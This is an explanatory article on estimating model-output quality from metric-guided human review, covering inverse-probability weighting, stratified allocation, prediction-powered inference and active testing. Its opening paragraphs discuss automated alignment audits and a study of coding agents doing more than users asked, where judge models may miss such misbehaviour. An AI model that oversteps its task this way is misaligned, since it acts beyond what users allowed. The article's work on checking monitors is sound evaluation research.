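Anthropic says Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The system card published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026 calls it Anthropic's most aligned model to date on the automated audit. This comparison is fair if the judge misses about as much misbehaviour in each model. To check that, readers need to know how many low-scoring transcripts people read for each model and how many of those contained misbehaviour. Another Anthropic system card lists evidence besides the audit, including reports from trial users and a review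 of training data, which could reveal failures that the judge misses.

In a smaller study, people did read some lower-scoring transcripts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether three coding models do more than the user asked. Judge models scored 900 sessions. To check each judge, people read ten sessions without seeing its verdicts: four it had marked as overeager, three it had not, and three borderline ones. Lim and Neo say this is too few to put a tight limit on the judges' errors. Even if people agreed with all three negative verdicts, up to 63% of the judge's negative verdicts could be wrong, since at that error rate there is still about a 5% chance (0.37³) that all three would be right.

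A useful audit would be laborious but feasible. A summary of Anthropic's method, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, gives a figure of 2,300 sessions per model. If people read the 100 highest-scoring transcripts and a random 300 of the other 2,200, and found no misbehaviour in the 300, then probably no more than about 20 of the 2,200 would contain any. Reading the 300 would take 100 hours at 20 minutes per transcript. The limit would apply only to the scenarios the researchers had written and to misbehaviour that a person can recognise in a transcript.

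## Estimating quality without bias from a metric-guided sample

An evaluator can use a metric to help choose which outputs people read and still estimate average quality without bias, meaning that estimates from many repeated samples would average out to the true value. This requires giving every output a known probability of being selected, above zero, and weighting each judged output by the inverse of that probability. A poor metric then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

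### Weighting outputs by their inclusion probability

If an output had a 1 in 30 chance of going to a judge, it counts 30 times: once for itself and 29 times for outputs that nobody read. Let *N* be the number of outputs, *π*ᵢ the inclusion probability of output *i*, and *y*ᵢ its human score (or, for a failure rate, 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't). The estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ,

where the sum covers only the outputs that people read. An output adds *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ to the sum with probability *π*ᵢ and otherwise adds nothing. On average it therefore adds *π*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ, which is what it would add if people read everything.

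An output with no chance of being selected adds nothing to the estimate, however bad it is. If people read only the flagged outputs in the 10,000-output example, no weighting of those outputs can reveal the true 5%. The formula gives the same misleading 3.5% as before, and dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, as some evaluators do, gives 35%.

The probabilities also have to be the real ones, so annotators can't skip outputs that are long or hard to judge.

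In the lottery described at the start, 300 low-scoring outputs each have a 1 in 2 chance of being selected and the 700 others each have a 1 in 14 chance, so the weights are 2 and 14. If each output is drawn separately, the number of judgements varies, usually between about 180 and 220. Drawing exactly 150 of the low-scoring outputs and 50 of the others keeps the same weights and fixes the total at 200.

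### How to divide 1,300 judgements

Suppose there is money for 1,300 judgements in the 10,000-output example. People could read all 1,000 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the 9,000 accepted ones, as in the correction for verification bias. Each of the 350 failures found among the flagged outputs then has a weight of 1, and each of the 5 or so found among the accepted outputs has a weight of 9,000/300 = 30. The estimated failure rate is (350 + 5 × 30)/10,000 = 5.0%.

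To see how precise this is, take a group of *M* outputs with a failure rate of *p*, from which people read a random *n*. If the group makes up a share *W* of all outputs, it adds approximately

*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*M*)

to the variance of the estimate. The last factor is the finite-population correction. It falls to zero when people read the whole group, because nothing is then left to chance. The flagged outputs therefore add no variance here, and the accepted ones add

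0.9² × (0.0167 × 0.9833)/300 × (1 − 300/9,000) = 0.0000428.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.0065 or 0.65 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,300 from all the outputs has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95/1,300 × (1 − 0.13) = 0.0000318 and a standard error of 0.56 points. Reading everything the metric flagged therefore gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the metric.

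The best division, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives each group judgements in proportion to *M* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 1,000 × 0.477 = 477 for the flagged outputs and 9,000 × 0.128 = 1,152 for the accepted ones. The flagged group should get 477/1,629 of the judgements, or about 380, which leaves 920 for the accepted group. The variance is then

0.1² × 0.2275/380 × 0.62 + 0.9² × 0.0164/920 × 0.898 = 0.0000167,

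and the standard error is 0.41 points.

| Plan | Flagged outputs read | Accepted outputs read | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged outputs, then accepted ones | 1,000 | 300 | 0.65 |
| Simple random sample | about 130 | about 1,170 | 0.56 |
| Same share of each group | 130 | 1,170 | 0.50 |
| Best division | 380 | 920 | 0.41 |

A simple random sample would need about 2,200 judgements to match the best division of judgements between flagged and accepted outputs. Under that division, a flagged output is almost four times as likely to be read as an accepted one. Accepted outputs still make up 71% of those read because there are nine times as many of them, and most of the uncertainty comes from the failures hidden among them.

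### When nobody knows the failure rates yet

The best division of judgements depends on the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to estimate. If the evaluator trusts the metric and assumes that only 0.1% of accepted outputs fail, the formula assigns 814 judgements to flagged outputs and 486 to accepted ones, and the standard error rises to 0.51 points. Assuming that 5% of accepted outputs fail is equally wrong in the other direction, but it assigns 254 judgements to flagged outputs and 1,046 to accepted ones, and the standard error is only 0.42 points. Overestimating hidden failures when planning is therefore safer than underestimating them.

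The second model, which has a new kind of hidden failure, has 1,030 flagged outputs. Reading all of them leaves 270 judgements for the accepted outputs and gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Using the division that was best for the first model reduces the standard error to 0.63 points, almost as low as with the second model's own best division.

Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, found that using a metric to allocate human judgements can make quality estimates less accurate. They grouped translated segments by document and gave more judgements to the documents whose metric scores varied most. For both English to German and Chinese to English, the average error was almost a quarter larger than with simple random sampling. When they instead gave each document judgements in proportion to its length, the error was smaller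 than with simple random sampling.

The proportional method recommended earlier, which takes the same share from each group, avoids this risk. It can do worse than simple random sampling only in unusual cases, such as when the groups hardly differ.

### Correcting the metric's average

The evaluator can also use the metric's scores after people judge the outputs. Suppose the metric's average score across all 10,000 outputs is 82. People judge a random 200 of them and give an average of 74, while the metric's average on the same 200 is 80. The metric overrates these outputs by 6 points on average, so the evaluator subtracts 6 from 82 and estimates an average human score of 76.

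The calculation is the same as starting from the human average of 74 and adding 2 points because the sample was slightly worse than usual according to the metric. Statisticians call this method control variates. Prediction-powered inference, a framework from 2023, uses the same idea for averages and many other quantities, together with confidence intervals. In its general form, the estimate is

*λ* × (metric's average on all outputs) + average over judged outputs of (human score − *λ* × metric score).

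The number *λ* sets how much the metric affects the estimate. At 0 the estimate is the human average, and at 1 it uses the full correction above. For any *λ* fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased, even if the metric's scores are far too high. The random sample shows the metric's average error, including its error on outputs with hidden failures.

A full correction (*λ* = 1) can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose the metric predicts that every flagged output fails and every accepted one is good, which gives a predicted failure rate of 10%. In a random sample of 1,300, people might find 74 failures (5.7%), partly because the sample happens to contain 156 flagged outputs (12%). The corrected estimate is 10% + 5.7% − 12% = 3.7%, which is further from the true 5% than the 5.7% from human judgements alone. Because the metric raises so many false alarms, *λ* should be smaller.

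The best *λ* is the covariance of the human and metric scores divided by the variance of the metric scores. Here it is 0.03/0.09 = 1/3, and the estimate becomes 5.7% − (12% − 10%)/3 = 5.0%. The standard error is 0.72 points with *λ* = 1, 0.56 without the metric and 0.50 with *λ* = 1/3.

Reading the same share of flagged and accepted outputs also gave 0.50. The two methods match because both use only whether the metric flagged an output. Liu and colleagues found much the same with real scores. After they divided the outputs into ten groups by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

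### How much human work the correction saves

If people judge only a small part of the outputs, the correction reduces the number of human judgements needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and metric scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half.

A metric reduces the number of human judgements needed by less when annotators disagree. The formula in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) implies a reduction of *ρ*²/(1 + *γ*). Here *ρ* is the correlation between the metric and true quality, and *γ* is the variance of repeated judgements of the same output divided by the variance of true quality between outputs. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, *γ* was about 1, which halves the reduction. A metric with a correlation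 of 0.5 would then reduce the number of judgements by 12.5%, and even a perfect metric would reduce it by only 50%.

Chaganty and colleagues tested the correction on about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, using metrics such as ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference. The correction cut the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no unbiased method using the same metric and a random sample can guarantee a larger saving without further assumptions. When they had annotators edit the summaries instead of rating them, *γ* fell to 0.36, but each edit cost $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

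Newer metrics have done better, but the gains vary by language pair. Saldías and colleagues simulated evaluations in which a professional annotator scored between 5% and 50% of the segments. They sampled each document in proportion to its length and used several metrics to correct the resulting estimate. On new test data, the average error fell by 21% for Chinese to English and by 7% for English to German and English to Russian. Because error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a 21% reduction means that evaluators could reach the same accuracy with over a third fewer judgements.

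They nevertheless advise against planning to read fewer segments on this basis. The error of a single sample varied so much that an evaluator couldn't tell when it was small enough to stop reading, and the guaranteed limits they calculated on the error were about ten times the typical error. They recommend using the correction to improve the estimate from a fixed number of segments.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used prediction-powered inference to estimate differences in human scores between translation systems. They used six datasets from WMT's 2022 to 2024 rounds. People had scored every translation in these datasets, so the true differences were known. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 segments with human scores and 800 with only metric scores, and checked whether the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference.

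Intervals calculated from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. More metric scores would narrow these intervals further but wouldn't remove the bias. After correction with human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. Even BLEU helped a little, though MetricX helped much more.

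In a comparison of two systems, the saving depends on how strongly the difference between their human scores on each segment correlates with the difference between their metric scores. Gao and colleagues recommend judging both systems on the same segments. Using different segments increased the variance of the corrected estimates by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. The usual significance test can produce too many false positives when there are very few human scores, so Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test for such cases.

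Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a language-model judge can save at most half of the human judgements when it is no better than the model it evaluates.

An invented example shows how such a limit can arise. A judge answers the same yes-or-no questions as a model and marks the model wrong whenever they disagree. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth at 0.67, which saves 45%. The saving approaches 50% as both improve, but never reaches it. If the judge shares half of the model's mistakes, the saving falls to 22%.

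### When the metric has chosen the judged outputs

The correction depends on a random sample. Suppose people judge the 200 outputs with the lowest metric scores instead of a random 200. The metric gives these an average of 45 and people give them 50, so the metric appears to underrate outputs by 5 points. The evaluator adds 5 to the overall average of 82 and reports 87, although the correct value is about 76.

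The lowest-scoring outputs include many good ones that the metric underrated, while the failures it overrated have high scores. The metric's average error on the judged outputs can therefore have the opposite sign from its average error on all outputs.

If the metric only influenced the probabilities, the evaluator can still make the correction by weighting each error. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimate

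(1/*N*) Σ [ *f*ᵢ + (*ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) ],

where *f*ᵢ is the metric's prediction and *ξ*ᵢ is 1 if people read the output and 0 otherwise. Every output contributes its predicted score, and each judged one also contributes the metric's error on it, multiplied by the inverse of its inclusion probability. If all the probabilities are equal, this becomes prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 1.

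### Sampling where the metric is uncertain

Zrnic and Candès make the selection probabilities proportional to the metric's uncertainty, so that people spend little time on outputs the metric is confident about. For a yes-or-no judgement, they measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of the two predicted probabilities. They report savings of over 80% compared with classical methods, in experiments with opinion surveys, census data and proteins.

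A metric can be confidently wrong about some failures in generated text. An output that the metric gives a 50% chance of failing has an uncertainty of 1, and one that it gives a 1% chance has an uncertainty of 0.02. If the probability that people read an output is proportional to its uncertainty, and they read the first with a probability of 1/2, they read the second with a probability of 1/100.

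Each output contributes to the variance in proportion to its squared error times (1/*π*ᵢ − 1). If the output with a predicted 1% chance of failing does fail, this product is 0.99² × 99 = 97. In a simple random sample of 13% of the outputs, it would be under 7. The estimate stays unbiased, but a blind spot can make it very imprecise.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adds protection against unreliable uncertainty estimates. Liu and colleagues tested a version of it on the 19 question-answering systems mentioned earlier, with a budget of 250 judgements per system. It had a lower error than its own variant with equal sampling probabilities for 18 systems. But it beat a random sample of the same share from each of ten score groups for only four systems, while an implementation of Zrnic and Candès's original method beat that sample for seven. The robust version also controls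 only the expected number of judgements, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines groups with a correction and allows a different *λ* in each group, which suits a metric that is, for example, accurate for news but erratic for speech. The method can also assign more judgements to groups that appear uncertain, but the evaluator can skip this step if the metric may be overconfident.

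### Choosing the next output after each judgement

*Active Testing* (2021) introduced a method that chooses outputs one at a time, using earlier human judgements to guide each choice. A second model predicts the size of the error on each remaining output, and outputs with larger predicted errors are more likely to be chosen.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, describe the weights that keep the estimate unbiased. If *T* is the total number of judgements and the *m*th draw picks an output that had probability *q*, its weight is

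1 + (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

If all *N* − *m* + 1 remaining outputs were equally likely to be drawn, *q* would be 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight would be 1. On the first of 1,300 draws from 10,000 outputs, an output with five times that probability of being drawn gets a weight of 0.30, and one with a tenth of that probability gets 8.8.

To stop any probability from becoming too small, the method sometimes picks uniformly at random from all the remaining outputs. If it does so in 20% of draws, every output has at least a fifth of the probability it would have if all were equally likely, so no weight can exceed 5. This matters most for failures that the second model also predicts to be unlikely.

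Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add a correction based on a predictor that takes little compute, and focus the sampling on outputs where the corrected errors are likely to be large. Their method beat earlier ones on numerical tables and image classification, so it is unclear how well it would work when annotators disagree about a translation. Choosing the next output only after each judgement also makes it hard to divide text evaluation among several people.

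Pooling earlier human scores with later ones can also bias the estimate. Liu and colleagues used a first round of judgements to decide how many more each score group should get, then took the ordinary average of both rounds within each group. This introduced a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points, because a group's early results affected how much they counted in its average. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

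### What an unbiased average can still miss

Removing the bias did not make the intervals in that experiment reliable. With an unbiased way of combining the two rounds, they contained the true value 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was correct on average but usually too small, because a few samples gave very large estimates that offset the many small ones.

Hidden failures can have a more extreme version of the same effect. Suppose 5,000 accepted outputs score so high that each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being read, and 50 of them fail. About 95% of the time, people read none of the 50, so these failures add nothing to the estimate. In almost all the other cases, people read one, which counts as 1,000 failures and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimates would average exactly 50 failures over many evaluations, but the evaluator runs only one.

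When evaluators see none of these 50 failures, the calculated interval also leaves out the uncertainty about them. Capping the weights after sampling would make the estimate more stable but bias it again, so it is better to set a minimum selection probability before drawing the sample. With a minimum of 1 in 30, for instance, no single failure can add more than 0.3 points to the estimate.

A more precise average for each system doesn't always make it easier to pick the best one. Liu and colleagues lowered the error for most systems by collecting more judgements for groups with high uncertainty according to the metric, but this made the best system harder to identify. They identified it in 97.2% of simulations, compared with 99.1% when they sampled the same share of each group.

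People can also estimate the average accurately without seeing the rare failures. The invented metric described earlier gave 80 to ten translations with a wrong dose and scored the other 990 perfectly. Its correlation with human scores was 0.86, so it could save about 74% of the judgements. If people would otherwise have read 100 of the 1,000 translations, they could now read 26 for about the same precision. But the chance that they see none of the wrong doses would rise from about one in three to three in four. A metric that is better on ordinary outputs reduces the number of outputs people need to read for the average, which makes them less likely to find the failures it misses.

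An evaluator who also wants to find failures can set aside suspicious outputs, such as those that users complained about, before drawing the sample. If people read every output set aside, each has an inclusion probability of 1 and counts once, while the random sample represents the rest. An output that draws a complaint after the sample is drawn is still worth reading, but the evaluator shouldn't simply add the failure to the estimate, because the sampled outputs already represent it.
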